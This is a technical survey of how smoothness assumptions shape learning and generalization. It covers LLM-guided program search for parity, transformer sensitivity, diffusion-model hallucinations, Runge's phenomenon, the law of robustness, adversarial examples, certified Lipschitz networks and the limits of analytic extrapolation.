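If a language has 128 symbols and the eight characters `sum(x)%2` form a complete program for parity, then with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01 the error bound is 4.8 percent, whether the inputs have 20 bits or 100. Finding that program is hard because there are about 7 × 10^16 strings of eight characters.

Singhal and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with suggestions from a language model. They showed the model 100 labelled examples, asked it for up to five Python programs, and kept the program that did best on another 100. The hardest parity task depended on 10 unknown bits out of 100, so there were about 17 trillion possible subsets. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-3.1-Pro, both with access to tools, found programs that were right on every test input. Networks trained on the same 200 examples by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its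 error, stayed near 50 percent accuracy. Another network, trained the same way on 100,000 examples, fitted them perfectly but scored 50.7 percent on new inputs.

These language models find familiar rules more easily, as well as short ones. With tools, GPT-5-Thinking scored 100 percent at recognizing prime numbers, but 80.6 percent when the label depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime, a change that adds only a few characters to the program. No method did much better than chance when the label depended on whether the output of SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, was odd or even, although the program for this rule is also fairly short. So a short rule can be learned in practice only if the search is likely to generate it.

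The choice of language matters too, because every function has a short name in some programming language.

### Transformers and parity

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can represent parity, but they have trouble learning it from inputs and answers alone. Researchers describe this difficulty in terms of sensitivity, the number of input symbols that would each change the output if flipped. For n bits, parity has sensitivity n on every input. The majority function, which is 1 when more than half the bits are ones, has an average sensitivity of only about √n, because flipping a single bit changes the output only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal.

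Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity, because its average sensitivity grows only about as fast as √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Two layers are enough under some impractical assumptions, and four under more realistic ones.

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that for long inputs, even tiny random changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity substantially change its answers, so training has to find an extremely small region of possible weights. In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became more fragile as the inputs grew, while the fragility of those for majority hardly changed.

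Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the table of a random function of 10 bits and used them to predict the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the difference was larger with fewer training examples. So transformers, too, tend to predict similar outputs for inputs that differ in few bits.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute parity once the inputs are long enough. The transformers they trained also failed to reproduce parity's sensitivity, but reliably learned majority. The theorem cannot fully explain this contrast, because it also applies to the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn well at moderate lengths. Shoshani and Shamir (2025),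 in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove a similar failure for networks with one hidden layer trained by a noisy form of gradient descent.

Parity becomes easy for a transformer that writes out intermediate steps. Given 1011, it can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, which gives odd, odd, even, odd. Each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays small however long the string is. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to write such running results for parity and related problems. The models solved every length tested, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased the written steps.

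This success depends on training examples that show the steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that parity is hard for gradient-based training without those steps. It also notes that Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations, can find an unknown parity rule from a number of examples proportional to the number of bits. The data therefore contain enough information, and the difficulty comes from how gradient descent uses them.

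A language model that has learned to reason in steps may not need new training to learn a parity function. In tests by Singhal and colleagues, GPT-5-Thinking without tools was given 200 labelled strings of 100 bits and then labelled 82 percent of new strings correctly. When the parity depended on only 10 unknown bits, the model scored 47 percent.

### Irregular targets in tables

In tabular data on bank clients or patients, the outcome may change abruptly at a particular age or income. A decision tree can represent such a threshold with one split. A neural network has to approximate it with a steep slope, and networks tend to learn gradual changes before sharp ones.

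Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets with up to about 10,000 training examples each. Methods that combined many trees performed best. To find out why, the researchers smoothed the training labels by averaging them over nearby inputs and tested the models on the original labels. Even slight smoothing markedly reduced the accuracy of the tree-based models but barely affected the networks. This suggests that the trees had been using irregular detail that the networks had missed.

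Irregularity was only part of the explanation. Uninformative columns also hurt the networks' performance more, and most of the networks made no use of the fact that each column has its own meaning.

Trees suit targets that jump at a few thresholds in individual columns, but they do not handle every irregular function well. In the parity example, splitting the eight inputs on any one bit leaves two odd and two even inputs on each side. The first split therefore brings no improvement, and choosing one split at a time gives no basis for picking the relevant bits. In the tests by Singhal and colleagues, random forests and XGBoost, a widely used method that adds trees one after another, scored about 50 percent on every parity task.

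Trees later lost their general advantage. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, newer neural networks such as TabM and RealMLP performed as well as or better than boosted trees. Foundation models for small datasets did too. These models are trained in advance on many other tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. By 2026, TabArena included seven foundation models, including TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026).

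TabArena measures accuracy, so it does not show whether the newer networks have learned to fit irregular targets or are more accurate for other reasons. Trees can still be more accurate on individual problems. Singhal and colleagues compared seven methods on five tabular datasets. TabPFN was the most accurate on two of them, but a single decision tree was best on chess endgames, with 94.1 percent accuracy against 93.1 percent for TabPFN. The outcome of a chess endgame follows exact rules, and moving one piece by one square can change it.

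### Blends from image generators

A smooth function can cause visible errors in the images a diffusion model generates. At each step of removing noise, a network estimates the score, the direction in which the probability of the data rises fastest. If the data form two separate groups, the score points towards the nearer group, so it changes very quickly near the midpoint between them.

For two equally common groups centred at 1 and 2, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the score rises from about −200 to about 200 within a few hundredths of the midpoint, where its slope is 39,600. A network that learns a gentler slope pushes samples only weakly near 1.5, so some finish between the groups, where there are almost no real data.

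Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, tested this explanation with three such groups, centred at 1, 2 and 3. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points and generated 100 million samples, some of which fell between the groups. These in-between samples became rarer when the researchers used more training data or moved one group further away, and disappeared when they replaced the learned score with the true one. This is strong evidence that errors in the learned score caused the in-between samples, at least in this simple case.

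Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on small images with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5 percent of the generated images did. They argue that the blending happens in the network's internal representation rather than in the pixels. Their evidence is a two-dimensional picture of that representation, in which images with two squares appeared between images with one square in different places. Such a picture can distort distances.

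A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with missing or extra fingers. Nobody knows the true score for such images, so the researchers could not repeat their most convincing test. Their explanation for the errors relies on the similarity to the simpler cases.

Blends are often detectable during generation, because the model's estimate of the finished image keeps changing in the late steps if the sample is between groups. Aithal and colleagues discarded samples with unstable estimates, which removed about 95 percent of the impossible samples in the artificial datasets and kept at least 95 percent of the valid ones. For hands, they could remove 80 percent of the faulty images while keeping 81 percent of the good ones.

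Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, connect these errors to the Lipschitz constant L of the learned score. At a distance t from the region where data are common, they prove that the model's probability density is at least

C exp(−St − Lt²/2)

where C is the lowest density at the edge of that region and S is the largest size of the score. A smaller L therefore forces the model to put more probability where there are no data. The reverse does not follow, because a larger L only weakens this lower limit and does not guarantee fewer errors.

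Bhosale and colleagues added a training penalty that favours steeper scores. The table shows the percentage of faulty images with and without the penalty, for a model that works directly on pixels and one that works on a compressed version of the image. An image is faulty if it shows a malformed hand, an impossible playing card or an illegal chess position.

| Images | Pixel model | With penalty | Compressed model | With penalty |
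|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.3 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Playing cards | 22.4 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Chessboards | 71.0 | 56.0 | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The penalty reduced faults in every case, but often by much less in the compressed model. It improved the general quality of the hand and card images too, so steeper scores may not be the only reason faults fell. Too strong a penalty increased faults again. An illegal chess position is not necessarily a blend of two legal ones, and even the steeper pixel model got most boards wrong.

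Removing all smoothing would defeat the purpose of the model. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows that a smoothed score can also produce valid new data. When training points are spaced along a line, smoothing lets the model generate points between them on the same line. In the turntable example, such a point would be a photograph of the mug at an angle missing from the training set. Smoothing helps there because valid photographs fill the space between the examples, whereas no normal hand lies between two arrangements of the same five fingers.

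A useful score therefore has to change slowly along a continuous family of images and quickly across the gaps between families. The penalty used by Bhosale and colleagues doesn't distinguish the two, because nobody knows in advance where the gaps are. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to find the gaps from the score's second derivatives, and sharpens the score only there.

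## Do trained models vary smoothly between their training examples?

A model can swing widely between its training examples even when the target function is smooth and the measurements are exact. Carl Runge described the standard example in 1901. The function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1 is a single hump, equal to 1 in the middle and about 0.04 at the ends, and its slope never exceeds 3.25. Exactly one polynomial of degree 20 or less passes through 21 points on this curve. If the points are equally spaced, the polynomial follows the hump in the middle but oscillates near the ends, and the oscillation gets worse with more points. The errors below are estimates from program output in Florida State University's *test interp fun* (2025), for the same function stretched to run from −5 to 5.

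| Equally spaced points | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 1.05 |
| 13 | 3.6 |
| 17 | 14.1 |
| 21 | 58.3 |

With 21 points, every input is within 0.05 of a point where the error is zero, so the polynomial can be off by 58 only if its slope exceeds 1,100 somewhere nearby. The function's second derivative never exceeds 50 in size, so by the earlier bound, straight lines between the same points are off by at most 0.0625.

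The Lebesgue constant Λ measures how much a polynomial can magnify errors in the outputs it passes through. Wu (2026) explains in *When do perturbed Chebyshev–Lobatto points remain Chebyshev?* that the total error is also at most (1 + Λ) times the error of the best polynomial of the same degree. For 21 equally spaced points, Λ is about 11,000, so measurement errors of 0.001 could move the polynomial by as much as 11.

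High-degree polynomials can interpolate accurately if the points are well placed. Chebyshev points, cos(jπ/n) for j from 0 to n, are denser near the ends of the interval, and for 21 of them Λ is below 3. Trefethen (2011), in *Six Myths of Polynomial Interpolation and Quadrature*, notes that polynomials through Chebyshev points converge to every Lipschitz function as the number of points grows. For Runge's function, they reach 15 correct digits at degree 182. However, people working with data on mangoes or patients can seldom choose where their examples fall. Wu proves that small displacements from the Chebyshev positions do little harm, but for 21 points the guarantee covers only displacements of less than about 5 percent of the spacing, measured as an angle.

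### Why large networks usually swing less

The polynomial has 21 coefficients for 21 points, so only one choice of coefficients fits. A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit them in many ways, and the training method determines which fit it reaches. The extra freedom makes the model smoother if the method favours fits that change gradually. When there is only one input variable, the fit with the smallest total squared slope joins neighbouring points with straight segments. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, show that one type of kernel machine approaches this fit as one of its settings goes to zero.

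Neural networks trained in the usual way have a related tendency, known as spectral bias or the frequency principle. A function on an interval is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and gradient descent usually fits the low-frequency waves first. Two groups discovered this independently in 2019, according to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026), and the highest-frequency waves often take several orders of magnitude longer to fit than the lowest.

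Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on a sum of ten waves with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network learned the waves in order from lowest frequency to highest. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) adds that this order does not depend on how large each wave is. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), the group also found that high-frequency noise in the data did not affect the network's performance.

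For some very wide networks, the neural tangent kernel explains this order. The kernel describes how a training step on one example changes the predictions for other inputs. It determines a rate λ for each wave, and the wave's remaining error after training time t is proportional to e^(−λt). Slow waves have higher rates. If the slow wave's rate is 100 times the fast wave's, about 95 percent of the error in the fast wave remains when training has removed 99 percent of the error in the slow wave. Stopping training then leaves a model with almost none of the fast wave.

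Training does not always favour low frequencies. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that training favours whatever patterns dominate the dataset as the network represents it, and gives a toy case in which a network learns waves near a chosen frequency before slower ones. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the strength of the bias also depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The bias towards low frequencies makes quickly varying targets harder to learn, so engineers counteract it by feeding the network sines and cosines of the inputs.

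### Fitting noise and still predicting well

People often train networks until they fit every example, including the mislabelled ones. The predictions of such a model have to jump to each wrong label and back. The model can still predict well on average if each wrong label affects only a tiny region of the input space.

The nearest-neighbour method with k = 1 does not keep these regions small enough. If 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible classifier disagrees with 10 percent of new labels. With plenty of examples, the nearest-neighbour method disagrees with 18 percent, because either the neighbour's label or the new label may be wrong.

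Belkin and colleagues analyse a method that does better while still fitting every example. It averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours, weighting a neighbour at distance t by 1/t^δ. The weight becomes infinite at a training example, so the model reproduces that example's label exactly. Suppose an input in three dimensions has nine neighbours labelled 0 at distance 1 and one neighbour wrongly labelled 1 at distance t. With δ = 1, the average is (1/t)/(1/t + 9), which exceeds 1/2 only when t is less than 1/9. The model therefore predicts the wrong label only inside a ball with 1/729 of the volume of a ball of radius 1. In ten dimensions, the fraction would be about 3 in 10 billion.

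The method's average squared error shrinks at the best rate that any method can guarantee if the average outcome is Hölder continuous, the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a bounded region, δ is less than half the number of dimensions, and k grows suitably with the number of examples, n. Fitting the training examples exactly does not worsen this rate, but the rate still slows as the number of dimensions grows (the curse of dimensionality). For a Lipschitz target in ten dimensions, the rate is n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many examples.

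Belkin and colleagues also extend the chain of straight segments to many dimensions. They divide the convex hull of the examples into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, and interpolate linearly within each one. As the number of examples grows, the extra squared error from fitting noise in d dimensions falls to at most 2/(d + 2) of the noise variance, which is a sixth in ten dimensions and about 2 percent in a hundred. However, this benefit of high dimension depends on new inputs falling inside the hull, which can require an enormous number of examples in a hundred dimensions, by the thresholds given earlier.

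A classifier can have good average accuracy and still make errors in many small regions. Belkin and colleagues prove that if every label has some chance of being wrong, any classifier that fits all its training examples will, given enough examples, misclassify inputs arbitrarily close to every input. This holds even for classifiers whose overall accuracy approaches the best possible. A random new input almost never falls in one of these regions, but someone who searches for one may find it.

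### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on how steep a model must be if it fits noise. Suppose there are n examples with d-dimensional inputs and outputs between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the output for a given input, so no model can have a lower mean squared error on new cases. If a model with p parameters has a mean squared error on its training set that is clearly below σ², then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

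√(nd/p)

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n examples in d dimensions, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd parameters. The second estimate ignores logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far the training error falls below the noise level.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. If typical images are about 1 unit apart and the constants are ignored, a model with 60,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 28. This minimum falls to about 7 with 1 million parameters and reaches 1 only at 47 million. The number of pixels probably overstates the relevant dimension. With an effective dimension of 15, the minimum for 60,000 parameters is about 4, and 900,000 parameters lower it to 1.

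Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with earlier experiments, in which networks became robust on MNIST with between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For effective dimensions between 15 and 150, the formula gives 1 to 10 million. By the same reasoning, robust models for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They call this comparison highly speculative because neither the effective dimension nor the noise level of real images is known.

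The proof uses a counting argument. If the inputs follow a suitable distribution in d dimensions, with d large, a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value at almost all of them, so it is unlikely to fit random labels of 1 and −1. For a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of fitting all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

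The condition on the distribution, called isoperimetry, requires that the chance of an L-Lipschitz function differing from its average by more than t be at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. The uniform distribution on a sphere and suitably scaled normal distributions satisfy it, and the theorem covers mixtures of such distributions. It also assumes that the parameters are not enormous and that small changes to them change the model only by a limited amount. The outputs must contain noise, and the model must fit some of it, so stopping training at the noise level can avoid the law's conclusion.

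The universal law of robustness gives a minimum steepness, so it does not imply that large models are smooth. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work finding that one type of model, the random features model, remains sensitive to small changes in its input however many parameters it has.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry assumption. For any distribution on a bounded region, they prove a weaker lower limit of order √(n/p), and another of order n^(1/d) that applies however large the model is. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 2 in 15 dimensions but only 1.01 in 784. They suggest that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on some distributions, which the weaker limit allows but does not prove.

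Several works from 2026 extend the law further:

- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks whose units are piecewise linear. This settles an earlier conjecture for such networks, up to one logarithmic factor. With three layers the limit is necessary, because Bubeck and Sellke found a counterexample without it.
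- Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, treat classifiers, whose outputs jump and so have no useful Lipschitz constant. They use the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. If a classifier fits noisy labels with only about n parameters, this distance must be small, and a large distance takes about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable by this measure.
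- Peter proves versions for a broader class of input distributions, for uneven mixtures, for models with several outputs, and for data in which each input depends on the one before, as in a series of measurements over time.

The law concerns the training set, but users care about new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two. If a model with Lipschitz constant L has mean squared error e on its training set, moving each training input by up to ρ can raise the error to at most (√e + Lρ)². With e = 0, L = 3 and ρ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0225. If the noise level is 0.1, however, the error on new cases is at least 0.1. A model that has fitted noise can therefore look accurate and stable around its training examples but do much worse on new ones.

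### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model's output changes although the correct output stays the same. In a typical test on CIFAR-10, an attacker may change each of a photograph's 3,072 color values by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference people hardly notice.

Small changes to many input numbers can add up to a large change in a network's output. Over short distances, a network's score for a class is often roughly linear. Suppose changing any one of the 3,072 input numbers by 1 would raise or lower the score by w. An attacker who moves every number by 0.031 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 3,072 × 0.031w, or about 95w. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is √3,072 × 0.031w, or about 1.7w. This helps explain why random noise seldom causes errors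 in a network, even when a deliberate search finds them easily.

On common image datasets, accuracy does not require such sensitivity. If the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes, 0.212 in CIFAR-10 and 0.094 in SVHN, hold for all images that occur, an image altered by less than half the gap is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that always chose the nearest class would be accurate, and no change of less than 0.106 in CIFAR-10 or 0.047 in SVHN could fool it. For two classes A and B separated by a gap γ, it could use the score

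(distance to B − distance to A)/γ

The score is at least 1 on A and at most −1 on B, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2/γ.

So smoothness and accuracy need not conflict on these datasets, and the fragility of actual networks must come from their training data and training methods. But the ideal classifier requires knowing every image in each class. When only the training images are known, the one nearest to a new image in pixel space often belongs to a different class. Wu and colleagues prove that for any learning method, there are distributions on which the number of examples needed to learn an accurate function with a small Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with dimension.

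The law of robustness applies only when the labels contain noise, so the gaps between classes do not contradict it. Real labels do contain some noise, and Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3 percent of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. A network that fits those examples has to be steep around them, even if the true classes are far apart.

### Models that change too little

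The opposite fault is excessive invariance, in which a model's output stays the same when the true output changes. The fingerprints that gave mirror-image molecules a distance of zero cause this fault in any model that uses them.

Training for robustness can also make a model keep the same label when the true class changes. Suppose a classifier's output must stay constant within 0.062 of every SVHN image. The midpoint between the two closest images from different classes is only 0.047 from each, so it would need both labels. The classifier must either break the requirement or misclassify one of the images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered the class according to human labellers, and found that models trained to resist adversarial examples kept the old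 label.

A test that only checks whether small changes to the input leave the output unchanged cannot detect this fault, because a model that gives every input the same label would pass.

### Rewording a question

For language models, the closest equivalent to a small change in pixels is a change of wording. A paraphrase may replace every word of a question without affecting the right answer, while inserting "not" adds only one word and may reverse it. A good model should ignore the paraphrasing but respond to the "not", and no standard metric covers both kinds of change.

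A language model's measured sensitivity to prompt wording depends partly on how researchers score its answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven language models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring methods that compare the probabilities of fixed answers or look for an exact match. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, accuracy varied much less between templates, and the models' ranking was more consistent.

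Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings, but under the second it spells out the number in 15 of its correct answers, such as "twelve" instead of "12". A program that accepts only digits reports a drop from 90 to 75 percent, although no answer has changed in meaning. A judge that accepts both forms reports 90 percent for both wordings.

But a stable average does not show that individual answers are stable. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings could fail on ten questions under the first and ten different ones under the second, so rewording would change 20 answers. Someone who relies on a particular answer needs to know how often it changes, which requires comparing answers question by question.

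### Building in a Lipschitz limit

Adversarial training, the most common defence against adversarial examples, searches for harmful changes to the input during training and teaches the model to resist them. Unlike a limit on the model's Lipschitz constant, it gives no guarantee against changes that the search missed.

A network is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Ten layers that each stretch by up to 2 give a bound of 1,024. Dividing each matrix by its largest stretch factor brings the bound down to 1. Other methods keep the matrices close to orthogonal, so that they preserve lengths, or penalize steepness in the training objective. More and colleagues list several such methods and note that the exact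 constant of a deep network is hard to compute.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much larger than the network's true constant. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A method that limits the product may therefore restrict the network more than necessary.

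Suppose every class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the top score exceeds the second-highest by m. Moving the input by a distance r can lower the top score by at most Lr and raise any other score by at most Lr, so the predicted label cannot change while r is less than m/(2L). If the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.3 and L = 1, the label stays the same when the input moves by less than 0.3.

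The size of L alone doesn't matter for a classifier. Von Berg and colleagues point out that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes L without changing any label. Dividing them by 100 makes both L and m 100 times smaller and leaves the guaranteed distance the same. A Lipschitz limit therefore need not reduce accuracy by itself. Accuracy suffers when training has to produce wide margins under that limit, or when the layers that satisfy it are harder to train.

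In practice, restricting networks in this way has substantially reduced their accuracy. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) improved these networks in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* by making them larger and using generated training images. On CIFAR-10, their best network classified just under 90 percent of test images correctly, whereas good unrestricted networks exceed 95 percent. For just under 80 percent of the images, the label was correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the image with a straight-line length of up to 0.14. This guarantee does not cover the usual test, which makes small changes to every pixel, because changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 0.031 gives a length of 1.7, about twelve times the guaranteed limit.

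Self-attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different tokens, is not Lipschitz in general, as von Berg and colleagues note. Dividing each weight matrix by the most it can stretch a vector is therefore not enough to limit how steeply a transformer's output changes. The designer also has to modify the attention operation or restrict its inputs.

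## How far beyond the data can smoothness carry a prediction?

Outside the examples, the Lipschitz band keeps widening with distance, so a useful prediction further out needs a stronger assumption. Assuming that the target has derivatives of every order is not enough. One counterexample is the function that equals 0 up to x = 1 and exp(−1/(x − 1)) beyond it, a shifted copy of the non-analytic function in the earlier table of smoothness conditions. All its derivatives at x = 1 are zero, because the exponential shrinks faster than any power of x − 1 as x approaches 1. The function equals 0.00005 at x = 1.1, 0.14 at 1.5 and 0.37 at 2. Adding 100 times this function to a smooth target leaves it smooth but raises its value at x = 2 by 37. Even exact measurements of the target and all its derivatives up to x = 1 would be the same with or without the addition.

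A numerical limit on one derivative is more useful. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes a method by Pfister and Bühlmann, who assume that a chosen derivative stays within the same limits outside the data as inside. Suppose f(1) = 1, the slope there is 2, and the second derivative has stayed between 1.5 and 2.5. Then f(2) must lie between 3.75 and 4.25, and f(3) between 8 and 10. The function above breaks this assumption because its second derivative is zero throughout the data and positive just beyond them.

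### Small errors in the data grow

An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so analyticity rules out the hidden change at x = 1, but only if the data are exact. The degree-n Chebyshev polynomial T_n stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1] and grows very quickly outside it. Adding 10^−6·T_30(x) to a target changes it by at most one millionth inside the interval, but by about 64 at x = 1.2. With T_40, the change at x = 1.2 is about 32,000.

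Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if there is any error in the data, however small, analyticity alone places no limit on the function's values elsewhere. Polynomials of every degree are analytic, and those of high degree can be tiny on the data and enormous nearby. A limit on the function's size over a larger region solves this problem by excluding such polynomials.

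That larger region has to include complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. They form a plane, and the ordinary numbers are a line in it. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth along the whole line, but its denominator is zero at x = i and x = −i. These two points limit how far we can predict the function from measurements on the line.

### The Bernstein ellipse

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, work out this limit for N + 1 equally spaced measurements between −1 and 1, each off by at most ε. They assume that the target is analytic inside a Bernstein ellipse and that its absolute value there is at most Q. The ellipse with parameter ρ has foci at −1 and 1, half-width (ρ + 1/ρ)/2 and half-height (ρ − 1/ρ)/2.

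For 1/(1 + x²), the largest possible ellipse passes through i and −i, so its half-height is 1. This gives ρ = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 and a half-width of √2 ≈ 1.41. (Strictly, the ellipse must be slightly smaller for the function to stay bounded in it.) Predictions can reach no further than x = √2. The function itself is only 1/3 at that point, but 1/(2 − x²) is analytic in the same ellipse and infinite at √2, so the assumption cannot rule out very large values there.

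The method fits a polynomial of limited degree by least squares. The target is a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, and the coefficient of T_n is at most 2Q/ρ^n. At a point x beyond 1, T_n(x) grows roughly like u^n, where u = x + √(x² − 1). A fit of degree M therefore has two sources of error at x:

- It leaves out the terms above degree M, which add up to roughly Q(u/ρ)^M. This error shrinks as M grows.
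- It magnifies the measurement errors to roughly εu^M, which grows with M.

The two are equal when ρ^M = Q/ε, so the best degree is about log(Q/ε)/log ρ. With r = u/ρ, the error at that degree is at most a slowly varying factor times

Q/(1 − r) · (ε/Q)^α(x), where α(x) = −log r/log ρ

The exponent α(x) is roughly the fraction of the data's correct digits that the prediction retains at x. It falls from 1 at the edge of the data to 0 at the edge of the ellipse. The table gives the bound for 1/(1 + x²), with Q = 1 and the slowly varying factor ignored.

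| x | α(x) | Bound if ε = 10^−6 | Bound if ε = 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.0003 | 4 × 10^−8 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 3 × 10^−6 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

At x = 1.2 the function equals 0.41, so the error bound of 0.08 is about a fifth of its value. At x = 1.3 the function equals 0.37, and the error bound of 1.2 is useless because it is more than three times that value. Making the measurements a million times more accurate moves the point where the bound reaches 0.08 only from x = 1.2 to about x = 1.28.

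For ε = 10^−6 the best degree is 15. Demanet and Townsend require the degree to be at most half the square root of N, so degree 15 needs about 1,000 measurements. This limit is needed to prevent Runge's phenomenon. Adcock, Platte and Shadrin (2018) explain in *Optimal sampling rates for approximating analytic functions from pointwise samples* that the number of equally spaced points must grow with the square of the degree to prevent it. With 101 measurements, the degree can be at most 5, and the bound at x = 1.05 rises to about 0.14 even if the measurements are exact.

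Beyond 1,000 measurements, a denser grid does not improve the bound, because the bound has to allow for the worst possible combination of measurement errors. If those errors are independent and random, the fit averages them out as measurements are added, but with N measurements the prediction error falls only in proportion to 1/√N.

### Why no method does essentially better

Demanet and Townsend also construct a fooling function, like the one for the Lipschitz limit. It is analytic in the ellipse and stays within ε of zero on the whole interval, but outside the interval it grows at the same rate as their error bound. If every measurement is zero, no method can tell this function from the zero function.

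The polynomial 10^−6·T_15(x), for example, never exceeds one millionth between −1 and 1, or 0.3 inside the ellipse, but it equals 0.006 at x = 1.2. Any prediction there is off by at least 0.003 for one of the two targets. This applies to neural networks as well as polynomials, because the argument depends only on the data and the assumption.

The shape of the region where the target behaves well also matters. Trefethen considers a function that is analytic and bounded in a strip of half-width 1 that extends infinitely in one direction, with data at the strip's end. One unit along the strip, a prediction keeps about a quarter of the data's correct digits, and two units along, it keeps about one in 18. Getting three correct digits at a distance of 2π, or about 6.3 units, requires data with 45,000 correct digits.

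Extrapolating in short steps, treating each result as data for the next, loses even more accuracy. Karl Weierstrass's classical method works this way, and over the same 6.3 units it divides the number of correct digits by about 26 million.

Some functions, such as sin x, are analytic at every complex number, so no ellipse limits them. In *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions*, Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar (2018) study such functions that grow no faster than e^(τ|x|), using measurements in which the signal fades with distance from the centre. Predictions can reach a distance roughly proportional to log(1/ε)/τ, where ε is the measurement error, so reducing the error from one millionth to one trillionth only about doubles that distance. The data contain essentially no information about the region beyond it, which they call "forbidden".

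### General bounds for distribution shift

Machine learning has a more general theory for inputs that differ from the training set. It treats training and test inputs as draws from two distributions, and bounds the error on the test distribution by the error on the training distribution plus a penalty for the distance between the two. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) argue in *Into the Danger Zone* that such bounds give little information about large shifts.

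A common choice of distance is the Wasserstein distance W. Imagine moving the training inputs until their distribution matches that of the test inputs. W is the smallest root-mean-square distance that this requires. As before, the model's error changes by at most L_f + L_m, the sum of the target's and the model's Lipschitz constants, per unit of distance. It follows that

test error ≤ training-distribution error + (L_f + L_m)·W

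where both errors are root-mean-square averages.

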